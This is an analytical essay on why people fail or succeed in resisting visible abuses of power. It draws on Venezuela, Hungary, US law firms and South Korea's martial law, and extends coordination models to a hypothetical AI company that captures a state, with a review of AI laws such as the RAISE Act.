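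### Venezuela and Hungary

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 produced unusually clear evidence of how people had voted. The country's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses can obtain copies. Opposition volunteers collected these copies and posted scans online. Sheets from more than four-fifths of the machines showed Edmundo González with about 67 percent of the vote and President Nicolás Maduro with about 30 percent. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with about 52 percent but did not publish results by polling station. The Carter Center, which had sent observers, said it could not verify the official result.

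Protesters filled the streets the next day, including in poor districts that had long supported the government. More than twenty people died in the unrest, and the authorities arrested about 2,000. The military leadership declared its loyalty to Maduro, and the supreme court endorsed his victory. González went into exile in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. He stayed in power for another year, until US forces seized him and his vice-president took over.

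A lack of common knowledge does not explain the protesters' failure well, because voters could look up the tally sheet from their own polling station and the whole country knew that the sheets were online. Maduro still had soldiers and police who would obey him, and his government drew much of its revenue from oil, so ordinary people had limited means of hurting it.

He also had strong reasons to fear leaving office, because US prosecutors had charged him with drug trafficking offences in 2020. In Little and colleagues' model, an incumbent who has more to fear from leaving will stay through larger protests. Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to her if nobody protests, and that this value falls steadily to 0 if all potential protesters turn out. If leaving is worth 0.7, she leaves when she expects more than 30 percent to turn out. If leaving is worth only 0.1, she stays unless she expects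 more than 90 percent. Clearer evidence of defeat can bring out more protesters without making it safer for her to leave.

Hungary held a parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, after sixteen years of rule by Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz. The contest was tilted towards Fidesz, whose allies owned much of the media. International observers had found that the previous election, in 2022, was well administered but lacked a level playing field. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a brief by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 seats, against 36.7 percent and 52 seats for Fidesz. Turnout was 79 percent. Tisza's majority of the vote gave it 71 percent of the seats because the voting system favours the largest party.

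Orbán gave up the premiership in May after losing the April election, and in June Fidesz re-elected him as its leader at its first congress since the defeat, according to Executive Digest's *Viktor Orbán reeleito presidente do Fidesz após derrota nas eleições de abril* (2026). He kept his party and the chance to compete again, which is the condition under which Przeworski and Fearon expect losers to accept a result.

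| | Venezuela, 2024 | Hungary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead | About 37 points, on the opposition's tally sheets | 18.6 points, on the official count |
| Official result | Incumbent won | Incumbent lost |
| Incumbent's prospects after leaving | Risk of prosecution in the United States | Continued leadership of his party |
| Outcome | Incumbent stayed | Incumbent left |

Maduro lost more heavily than Orbán but stayed in office, so the size of the defeat alone cannot explain why Orbán left. In Hungary, the main distortions came before the vote, and local commissions that included party delegates counted paper ballots. The official count therefore showed the defeat, and to stay, Orbán would have had to defy a result that his own state had announced. In Venezuela, officials announced a victory for Maduro, which gave soldiers and judges a pretext for staying loyal.

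The comparison does not prove that fear of protest led Orbán to give up power. Hungary belongs to the European Union, which was withholding €16.4 billion from the country, and its army had no recent history of deciding who governs. Orbán may also have believed that a leader who loses an election should leave office. A peaceful handover looks the same under any of these explanations, just as a government's compliance with a court order looks the same whatever the reason for it.

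Tisza's supporters were also evidently able to learn about one another before election day, despite a tilted media system. *Breaking the Spell* counts more than 2,500 local groups, called Tisza Islands, and says Magyar visited over 700 towns and villages. It also describes Orbán's use of AI in the campaign as a flop, though this is a campaigners' judgement, not a measured effect.

### What has to stay checkable

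An election works as a public signal only if people outside the dominant actor's control can check a few things about it. The simplest is whether it takes place on schedule, because anyone can notice a missed election. A clause that lets the government postpone the vote in an emergency weakens the signal, because people may disagree about whether the emergency is real.

Paper ballots let people detect a false electronic count by opening a random selection of ballot boxes and counting by hand. If someone has altered the totals for 5 percent of the boxes, a check of 60 boxes has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the dominant actor cannot choose or predict which boxes the auditors will open.

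Counts from each polling station make the national total harder to falsify. If officials post the count on the door before sending it to the capital, and party witnesses keep signed copies, anyone can add up the figures. A ruler who wants a different total must then contradict the copies, publish numbers that do not add up, or withhold the breakdown. Everyone could see that Venezuela's electoral council had withheld it.

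In a parallel tally, an independent group collects counts from all polling stations or a sample of them and calculates the result. If the incumbent's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 15 points, a random sample of 500 similarly sized stations gives the national share to within about 1.3 points, 95 percent of the time. Such a sample would easily expose a false total like the one in Venezuela, but it could not show who won a race decided by half a point. The group needs a reputation for honesty among supporters of both sides, and it should commit, before it knows who has won, to publishing its result.

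These checks add little if one actor controls all of them. Suppose an AI company in a captured state supplies the voting machines, adds up the counts and runs the AI assistant that people use to check the totals. Agreement among the three would be weak evidence of an honest count. This is an inference from the theory, since neither Fearon nor Little and colleagues considered such a company. Volunteers who photograph paper tally sheets and add them up by hand would still provide a separate check, if they could enter the polling stations and publish their results.

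### Elections that advertise strength

Many autocrats hold elections they do not intend to lose, and such elections can discourage resistance. The Monkey Cage's *Electoral Fraud* (2009) suggested that rulers had learned from the colour revolutions to falsify elections before polling day, because last-minute manipulation had proved less reliable. The political scientist Alberto Simpser has argued that rulers often cheat much more than they need to win, because an overwhelming margin persuades opponents and officials that resistance is hopeless.

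The coordination theory can also explain how an election discourages protest. If the result makes opponents expect few others to protest, they stay home, just as a royal procession could encourage obedience. Little and colleagues mention that academic bloggers saw this effect in Russia in 2012, when Putin's unexpectedly strong result may have weakened an opposition movement that had grown after his party's weaker result the year before. Even a result that nobody believes can discourage opponents. If officials across the country are willing to report 90 percent for the ruler, people learn that those officials are unlikely to defect.

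Controlled elections are nevertheless risky for rulers, who can misjudge how people will vote. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), called a presidential election for September 2000, months before his term was due to end, because he expected to win easily. Poland's communist government allowed a partly free vote in 1989, and the scale of Solidarity's victory stunned the country. In both cases the rulers expected to survive the election, and their opponents learned from it how numerous they were. An election with no independent candidates and no checkable count carries little of this risk, and for the same reason it does little to help the opposition coordinate.

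A ruler with better forecasts would make fewer such mistakes. An AI company whose systems talk to most voters every day might know months in advance that its preferred candidates would lose. It could then have the state disqualify a popular opponent early, on a technicality, and still hold the election on time and count the votes honestly. The opposition would lose the election result that might have shown its strength, and would be left with a minor legal dispute that many people would not consider worth protesting.

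## Why visible breaches often go unresisted

People may hear a court condemn the dominant actor, know that everyone else has heard it too, and still do nothing. In Weingast's game, the sovereign pays one group not to join the resistance. An elected leader often doesn't need to pay his supporters, because they already get policies they want while he is in office and would lose those policies if they helped remove him.

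### Voters who excuse their own side

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) measured how much Americans would give up to punish an undemocratic politician. In August and September 2018, 1,691 people in a nationally representative survey each made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies and personal details varied at random. In seven of the choices, one candidate also took an undemocratic position. For example, some wanted fewer polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, and others said the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

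In Graham and Svolik's survey experiment, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 percent on average. But the random design produced some candidates whose policies did not match their party, which made it easier for respondents to vote against their own side. Among combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the loss shrank from 11.7 points to 3.5. In contests between the two parties, 63.1 percent of respondents backed their own side's candidate when both candidates were democratic, and 54.8 percent did when their own candidate was not, so about 13 percent of that candidate's supporters defected.

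One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents had correctly rated these breaches as undemocratic. Yet a candidate who proposed to ignore court rulings lost only 14.1 points, less than one convicted of underpaying taxes or one reported to have had extramarital affairs. These voters would learn little from a judgment that such conduct is unlawful.

Graham and Svolik's model explains how polarisation protects undemocratic candidates. Suppose policies lie on a line from −1 to 1, with voters spread evenly along it and candidates at 0.2 and −0.2. A voter's dislike of a candidate grows with the square of the distance between their policies, multiplied by a weight *a*, and rises by a further *d* if the candidate is undemocratic. If the candidate at 0.2 takes an undemocratic position, he loses the voters between the midpoint and

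d / (2a × 0.4)

With *d* at 2 and *a* at 8, this point is at 0.31, so he loses about 16 percent of the electorate. Voters further to his side keep supporting him because they dislike his rival's policies more than his conduct. If the candidates stood at 0.4 and −0.4 instead, the distance between them would double and the loss would halve to about 8 percent, even if voters valued democracy just as much.

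A real election in Montana fits the experiment. The day before a special election for Congress in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who was questioning him. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare how postal and election-day votes had shifted since the previous November. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines, and he won by six points.

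Even a small penalty can deter a politician in a close race. Losing 3.5 points would defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won 53 to 47. The same loss would not change the result in a safe seat, and a leader who has tilted the electoral system has more safe seats.

Later studies dispute how pessimistic these findings should make us. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, pooled similar experiments and found that respondents reliably punished undemocratic behaviour on average, but the average hid an important subset of contests. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, objected that most experiments show people a single act by someone not yet in office. Voters may reasonably wait for a second or third breach before concluding that a leader is dangerous.

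Yeung asked 4,234 American adults to consider a hypothetical governor who shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party. The governor took six actions three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote for removal in a recall election. When the actions were undemocratic, 81 to 82 percent of respondents chose removal at least once. But so did 60 percent of those whose governor took actions that were controversial but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill or deferring the budget. The undemocratic conduct therefore accounts for only about 21 points. Respondents also did not have to choose a replacement, so someone who disliked the governor's conduct but did not want the other party in office could vote for removal without electing that party.

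The studies also disagree about whether people fail to see a breach or see it and excuse it. *Democracy I Like*, a study of Germans and Poles, found that much of the variation in reactions came from how strongly people supported liberal democracy, with its protections against majorities. *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova, 2026) cites recent research which found that Americans' divisions over democratic norms often depend on which party stands to gain. A trusted court might persuade someone who has misjudged an act, but it can do much less with someone who recognises the breach and prefers its results.

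None of these experiments measured what respondents expected of one another. A survey ballot is secret and carries no risk, so the answers reveal people's motives. A supporter who disapproves of her own side might still join a public protest if she expected many fellow supporters to join too, but these studies do not show how often that would happen.

### Lawful steps that add up

The undemocratic positions in Graham and Svolik's survey were easy to recognise, but a patient leader can avoid such obvious breaches. The legal scholar and sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele described the method in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). A leader wins an election, claims a mandate for reform, and uses ordinary legal procedures to remove the limits on his power one at a time. Many of the new rules resemble rules in some respectable democracy, so he can defend them by citing foreign examples. Scheppele had earlier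 called the result a "Frankenstate", because it combines parts that look normal on their own into something monstrous.

Hungary is Scheppele's main example. Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010, which let his party change the constitution alone. According to IGCC, a University of California research institute, constitutional and ordinary laws then weakened the judiciary and restricted the press and civil society. One of these laws lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them, many in senior posts. The European Court of Justice ruled against the law in November 2012. The judgment was public and clear, but it treated an attack on judicial independence as age discrimination in employment. By then the government had also filled many of the vacancies.

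Varol (2015), in *Stealth Authoritarianism*, argues that authoritarians now use the same legal mechanisms as democracies, which makes their conduct harder to detect and reverse. Haggard, in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, concludes from sixteen cases that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes part of the confusion to defenders of democracy, who prepare for violent takeovers and flagrant breaches and therefore often disagree about whether a step that looks lawful is a threat.

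Several game-theoretic models explain how people can leave visible breaches unresisted. They make different assumptions about what citizens know, and a public signal could fix only some of the failures they describe.

In the model in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025), citizens cannot tell an ambitious reformer from a would-be autocrat. Both want a reform that gives the government more power, but only the autocrat will abuse that power. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides payoffs for a worked example. Suppose policy can range from 0 to 1, citizens want 0.4, and the leader asks for enough power to move it from 0 to 0.6. Citizens lose the square of the distance between the policy they want and the one they get. If the leader is an autocrat, they also lose the square of the power he has gained.

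| Citizens' choice | Leader is a reformer | Leader is an autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the leader | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| Replace him and return to 0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

In the model, citizens would remove a leader they knew to be an autocrat, but they keep one whose intentions are uncertain as long as they think the chance that he is an autocrat is below a third. They can therefore bring an autocrat to full power even though they strongly oppose autocracy. A ruling on whether the leader's proposed reform is lawful would not help them much, because autocrats and non-autocrats propose the same reform. They need evidence of what he intends. A survey experiment that Chiopris and colleagues ran in Poland supported the model's predictions.

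In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2019), citizens see each step the leader takes and understand that it makes him harder to remove later. If they find him much more appealing than his likely challengers, they consent anyway, because they do not expect to want a replacement. If they find him very unappealing, they oppose him whatever he does, so he can stay in office only by undermining elections. Democracy is safe between these extremes, where voters might want a different leader and the incumbent can still hope to win fairly. Better detection would not stop the popular leader in this model, because his supporters already know what he is doing.

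In *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine 2021), the rival party, rather than the voters, restrains the party in office. Two parties alternate in office, and each could use lawful methods, such as redrawing electoral districts, to make its own defeat less likely. Each holds back because the other would retaliate. This restraint depends on the law giving both parties similar room to tilt elections. Suppose one party can raise its chance of keeping office to 80 percent and the other only to 60. If both tilt elections whenever they govern, the first party will hold office two-thirds of the time in the long run, so it has little to fear from retaliation.

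Helmke and colleagues apply this to the United States, where Democrats' concentration in cities makes their votes easier to dilute. Courts can't help against a tilt that the law permits, and may even reassure people by upholding it. In 2025, Texas drew a new map intended to give Republicans five more seats in Congress, and California answered with one intended to give Democrats five more. California's earlier restraint slowed its retaliation. The state had given redistricting to an independent commission, so its leaders first needed voters to approve a constitutional amendment.

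Yeung's experiment offers some evidence that small first steps protect a leader. When the governor began with the act the public considered least harmful, 30 percent of respondents chose removal after the first act, and 46 percent had done so by the second. When the governor began with the most harmful act, 52 percent chose removal after the first act. However, an irregular order protected the governor about as well as gradual escalation, and the share who never chose removal was the same in every sequence of undemocratic acts. Respondents could also still vote the governor out after the sixth act, whereas in reality the first five might have made that impossible.

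Ambiguous acts can also make it harder for people to respond to obvious breaches later. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, calls this sowing "seeds of doubt". Suppose group A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that group B would defend the rules against any leader. The government then does something that half of sincere defenders would consider lawful, and B stays silent. If a group that doesn't care about the rules always stays silent, A's confidence in B should fall to 67 percent, even though B may have acted in good faith. If the act had been an obvious breach, B could have removed A's doubt by protesting.

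An aspiring autocrat therefore has a reason to seek out disputes over doubtful acts, even when he gains little from each one. Ingham's theory also gives democratic politicians a reason to avoid lawful acts that many people would find suspect, although he accepts that this restraint sometimes does more harm than good.

### Law firms that settled one at a time

In the spring of 2025, large American law firms faced orders they could easily recognise as threats. Many settled, even though every trial court that ruled on the orders also concluded that they were threats.

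Between 6 March and 9 April, President Trump signed executive orders against five firms that had employed his adversaries or worked on causes he opposed. The orders suspended security clearances, restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four of the firms sued.

| Firm | Executive order | Judge temporarily blocked it | Final ruling for the firm |
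|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | 12 March | 2 May |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | 28 March | 23 May |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | 28 March | 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | 15 April | 27 June |

All four judges held the orders unconstitutional, chiefly because the orders were retaliation against the firms for their advocacy. Presidents of both parties had appointed these judges, so the firms, unlike observers of the later Anthropic litigation, did not have to choose between rival courts.

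The fifth firm, Paul Weiss, settled on 20 March. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Eight more firms then made deals before he had signed any order against them: Skadden on 28 March, Willkie Farr and Milbank in the next few days, and Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader on 11 April. The nine firms promised $940 million of free work in total. All nine deals came after a judge had blocked the order against Perkins Coie, and the last five came after judges had blocked two more orders.

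Brad Karp, the chairman of Paul Weiss, explained the decision in a message to the firm. He wrote that winning in court would not have solved the main problem, which was that clients saw the firm as out of favour with the administration. He had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but some had instead tried to recruit its lawyers and take its clients.

This resembles divide and conquer, with Paul Weiss as the victim and its competitors as the beneficiaries. Trump did not have to pay the competitors, because they stood to gain any clients who left Paul Weiss. He then offered each remaining firm safety in exchange for concessions. Each firm that accepted protected itself but left the next one more isolated, and the terms left open what he might ask for later. In April he suggested that the firms could spend their promised hours on trade negotiations and coal leasing.

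The courts' role differed from that of a court in Weingast's model, however. A single firm could win an enforceable ruling against its executive order without anyone's help, but it needed a coalition to reassure its clients. If all the largest firms had refused to settle, a company worried about offending the president would have had few comparable firms to move to. The judgments protected the firms that sued, but a frightened firm could not learn from them whether its competitors would settle.

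More than 500 firms did resist collectively in April by signing a brief supporting Perkins Coie, though hardly any of the very largest signed. Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which had settled, to Jenner & Block, which was suing. Clients could therefore reward resistance as well as punish it, but the firms that settled in March could not have known this.

Different interests may explain the split just as well as failed coordination does. Several of the firms that settled earn much of their money from mergers and private equity, where clients need approval from federal regulators. Susman Godfrey specialises in lawsuits, and fighting the government may have helped it attract clients. If a firm would have settled no matter how many others resisted, better coordination could not have changed its decision.

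The government appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit. In early March 2026 it asked to drop the appeals, then said a day later that it would pursue them after all. The reversal kept the threat in place nearly a year after the first settlement, even though the government had lost every trial.

### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree soon banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. The Assembly has 300 members, so opponents of martial law needed 151 votes.

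Police tried to close off the Assembly, and soldiers arrived by helicopter. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, broadcast live from his phone as he climbed a fence into the grounds. He asked citizens to come, and thousands did. Aides barricaded doors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at soldiers who had broken in through the windows. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's own party, whose leader had already condemned the declaration. Yoon announced at about 4.30 a.m. that he would comply.

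The vote could not physically stop the soldiers, who were already inside the building, but it changed what they could expect. Before the vote, a soldier might have believed he was carrying out a lawful order. Afterwards, he knew that everyone watching had seen the Assembly use its power to end martial law, and that a court might one day examine what he did next.

Many soldiers and officials had hesitated before the vote. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the chamber. He did not do so. Another officer told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the bridge to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and credited the Assembly's quick vote to the citizens who resisted and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

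Partisan loyalty soon returned. On 7 December, Yoon's party defeated the first attempt to impeach him when most of its members boycotted the vote. A second attempt succeeded a week later by 204 votes to 85, and at least 12 members of his party voted in favour. In January 2025 his supporters stormed a court that had approved his detention. Lee won the presidential election that June. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and he appealed.

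### What differed between the cases

The two cases differ in several ways that the coordination theory treats as important.

| | US law firms | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Broad constitutional rights that judges had to apply to a new kind of order | An explicit duty to lift martial law after a majority vote |
| Time to an official answer | Six days for a temporary order, eight weeks for the first final judgment | About two and a half hours |
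| What potential resisters could see | Rivals negotiated privately and announced finished deals | Live video showed lawmakers, soldiers and the crowd |
| People whose cooperation the president needed | Many firms and clients gave way | Many soldiers and officers held back |

In both countries, the public knew what the president had done. But a Korean lawmaker deciding whether to climb the fence could also see others climbing it, whereas a law firm's managers usually learned that a competitor had settled only after the deal was done. Events in Korea also moved quickly, leaving Yoon little time to approach lawmakers separately or replace reluctant officers. The rule gave people a specific goal, getting 151 members into one room, which they could pursue without agreeing on whether Yoon was a tyrant or what should happen to him.

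Where resistance failed or stayed weak, the people whose help mattered usually had something to lose by giving it. Loyal voters would have lost their preferred policies, and competing law firms would have lost an opportunity or risked an order against themselves. When erosion is gradual, those who stay quiet can also say that nothing unlawful has happened yet. A court ruling can remove that excuse, but it doesn't change what anyone stands to lose.

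These cases cannot establish which differences caused the different outcomes. The Korean events are famous because resistance succeeded, and the law firms' settlements because they were surprising. Yoon was also unpopular, had planned poorly, and faced an opposition that held 192 seats. If his own party had controlled the Assembly, the same constitutional rule might never have produced a vote. Many Koreans remembered living under military rule, which may have made them readier to resist than people elsewhere.

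A constitutional rule was not enough to end martial law in South Korea in May 1980. The constitution already obliged the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demanded it, and the Assembly planned to meet on 20 May to consider making that demand. On 17 May General Chun Doo-hwan had martial law extended to the whole country. Troops who obeyed him sealed off the Assembly building, and the members never held their vote.

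## When the dominant actor is a company

Yoon and Chun both acted as officials, and South Korea's constitution set out what the president had to do if the National Assembly objected. No constitution sets out what an AI company must do if a legislature objects to its influence over ministers. If such a company took the sovereign's place in Weingast's game and acted through officials it had captured, enough groups acting together could still defeat it, but they might not agree that it had done anything wrong.

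### What would count as a transgression

Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments. In the United States, the First Amendment stops officials from suppressing a newspaper, but it does not stop a company from leaving that newspaper out of its AI assistant's answers. *Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) argues that technology companies fall short of sovereignty because they can influence users but cannot enforce rules as a state does. A company that has captured a state can have officials enforce its rules through the police and courts.

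When the company works through officials, some of its conduct falls under the constitution again. If a ministry refuses a church a permit because the church criticised the company, the refusal is an official act, and a court can strike it down. But the judgment is against the ministry. The minister may resign, the company can cultivate a successor, and people who united against the minister may disband. To turn them against the company, someone would have to prove its part in the refusal, probably with documents that only the company and the ministry hold.

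Much of the company's control would not require an unlawful order. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the power of autonomous AI can bypass the state "except in its role as a consumer", and purchasing contracts can settle large questions of authority. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as being over whether a company may withhold its service from uses the state considers lawful. The government gave Anthropic a public deadline of 5.01 p.m. on 27 February, and later worked on purchasing rules that would give the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use.

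In that dispute the government made its demand openly. A company that had captured the purchasing office could obtain the opposite terms, such as a right to suspend a ministry's systems, in a routine contract renewal. Orbán's government had to pass its laws in public, but few people would read this clause, and those who did might consider it ordinary business. A minister could also follow the company's advice every time without breaking any law.

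Older laws forbid some routes to capture. Paying an official for a decision is bribery, and most people would recognise it as wrong. Hiring the same official two years later is often legal, even if both sides had the job in mind all along.

### Public rules for AI companies

Lawmakers have also written rules specifically for AI developers. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Six companies have signed a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

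| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | A breach people could recognise | Who can rule on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans in effect since February 2025, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Selling a system that manipulates people into serious harm | Regulators and courts |
| SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Failing to publish a safety framework, or breaking it | Courts, if the attorney general sues |
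| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, or failing to report a serious incident within 72 hours | Courts, if the attorney general sues |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Having no outside evaluators or independent board oversight | Nobody with legal power to enforce it |

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing political control. It bans some manipulative systems and classifies AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, although it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises the Act for sorting systems by their use. It argues that this directs scrutiny to particular products after developers have made the main design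 choices, and gives too little attention to the concentration of power further upstream.

The American state laws concern accidents and misuse. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model doing certain things, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A company could direct half the ministries in a country without causing such an incident. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so captured federal officials might exempt some conduct from the law by authorising it.

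The RAISE Act is more useful as a public signal where it turns a company's promises into obligations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its framework. The company can write a vague framework or weaken it later, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within thirty days.

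Incident reports are much less public, because they go to a state office and are exempt from New York's public records law. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report containing only anonymised and combined information about incidents. In the terms used earlier, each incident report is closer to a letter than to an announcement over a loudspeaker. Because private citizens cannot sue under the act, a captured attorney general could also keep a breach out of court.

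The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. If the act restrains a large developer, it will probably do so mainly because customers, investors and other governments react to a public finding.

New York is still building the system. In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and an enforcement unit was announced on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. Similar laws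 in several states offer some protection against capture, because a company that controlled one attorney general would still face the others. Matching wording also makes contradictory rulings less likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York amended its act to align it with California's.

The White House Accord probably had a much larger audience than any of these statutes. President Trump signed it with the heads of leading AI companies around a table. He called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders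 Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

A pledge can work as a focal point without legal force, and a company that signed it cannot easily claim that others imposed the rule. But people also need to agree on when the company has broken it. If a board reads only a summary of an audit, people may disagree about whether that is oversight or a sham, and no court will settle the dispute. A company can also withdraw from a pledge on its own, whereas a statute lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

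Compliance with the call for outside evaluators is easier to check, because anyone can ask a company to name them. The names alone would not show whether the evaluators were thorough.

If a rule is confidential, the public has nothing to compare a company's conduct with, even if the company breaks the rule or officials quietly waive it. The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that the framework's benchmarking process is classified. In September, a group of advocates used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework.

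### Victims and beneficiaries

The company's potential opponents include people who profit from it. In the game, each group could be harmed by one of the dominant actor's acts and benefit from the next.

| Group | What it might gain by staying quiet | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Cheap services they depend on | Payments |
| Investors | Higher profits | New capital |
| Contractors | More orders | Chips, electricity and construction |
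| Government agencies | Lower costs and easier work | Contracts, permits and enforcement |
| Rival firms | A share of the market | An alternative supplier for everyone else |

A nurse may use the company's assistant at home, work in a hospital that runs on its software and own its shares through her pension fund. Even if the company harms her as a citizen, she may lose money when others punish it. Rival firms are especially important because customers need an alternative before they can leave. But rivals can also profit from staying quiet, as other law firms could when Paul Weiss's clients became nervous.

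A rich company can afford to pay more of these groups. In Weingast's repeated game, the beneficiary B gives up an extra 6 in every later round if it abandons A. With a discount factor of δ, the smallest single payment that would tempt B to do so is

6δ/(1 − δ) − 1

This payment is 5 when δ is 1/2 and 23 when δ is 0.8. The original sovereign gained only 3 from robbing A, or 2 after paying B the usual 1, so even the smaller payment would have exceeded its gain. If an AI company gained 30 from the same harm to A, it could afford either payment.

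The ten-group example gives a similar result. Seven groups have to resist, so the dominant actor is safe if it can keep four from resisting. A group gets at most 6 by resisting, so a payment slightly above 6 would keep it from doing so whatever it expected the others to do. Buying off four groups therefore costs about 24, which is 80 percent of the dominant actor's gain if the transgression is worth 30 to it, and 8 percent if it is worth 300. The cost is the same in both cases because it depends on what the groups would gain from resisting.

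The company might not have to pay at all. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that an outsider can sway a committee at almost no cost by promising bribes only to members whose votes turn out to be decisive. Suppose the company promises each of the ten groups 7 if it stays out and resistance fails by one group, 3 if it stays out and resistance succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Staying out is then better for each group whatever the others do, so nobody resists and the company owes nothing.

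The promise to pay after a successful revolt is the weak point, because a defeated company may be unable or unwilling to keep it. If the groups do not believe it, resistance by all ten is an equilibrium again, and a public signal can help them coordinate on it. Cheap side payments are therefore most dangerous when people expect the company to survive whatever they do.

Wealth also gives the company more to lose. Suppose it earns 60 by behaving well, and a transgression brings in another 30, of which it pays 5 to a beneficiary. It gets 85 if it succeeds and 0 if the groups defeat it, so it takes the risk when it thinks the chance of defeat is below 29 percent. The threshold for Weingast's sovereign, who gets 8 from a successful transgression and 6 from behaving well, was 25 percent. The larger surplus makes the company only slightly more willing to take the risk, but much better able to reduce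 the chance of defeat.

A dominant company may also reverse the financial leverage that Parliament had over William III. In the fictional story of Apex AI, AI companies pay most federal taxes. A government that depended on those taxes would have to worry about losing them, much as William worried about losing Parliament's money.

### Why keep a court that could bring you down

A company that had captured a state could try to close the state's courts, but it might have a reason to keep them. In Myerson's model of autocrats, a leader may be unable to recruit supporters unless he accepts a court that could remove him.

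In the model, an island's ruler collects an income until a challenger defeats him. He needs captains to fight challengers and can reward them only after winning. In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives once every five years on average. Fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5 percent a year. When both sides have 30 captains, each side wins half the time, and a captain will fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year. The ruler then pays his captains 75 a year in total and keeps 15.

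After a victory, the ruler is tempted to keep all 90. That income is worth 360 to him, even though it will last only until the next challenger arrives and no one defends him, while keeping his promises is worth 100. The captains can foresee this, so they refuse to fight for him and he never wins power.

The ruler can solve this problem by gathering his captains in a court where they hear one another's complaints. If he cheats one, they all lose confidence in him and he falls at once. He therefore gains nothing by cheating, so the captains can believe his promises. Myerson calls this a strong court. With it, the ruler's prospects on the eve of battle are worth 50 rather than 0. With a weak court, the captains would abandon a cheating ruler only when the next challenger arrived, and in this example he could recruit nobody against rivals with more than about 16 captains. An absolute ruler, whose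 captains cannot hear one another's complaints, could recruit nobody against rivals with more than about 12.

Myerson argues that a leader's fear of losing supporters can also give a written constitution its power. If he has always proclaimed that he obeys the constitution, his supporters may see a violation as a sign that he would cheat them too.

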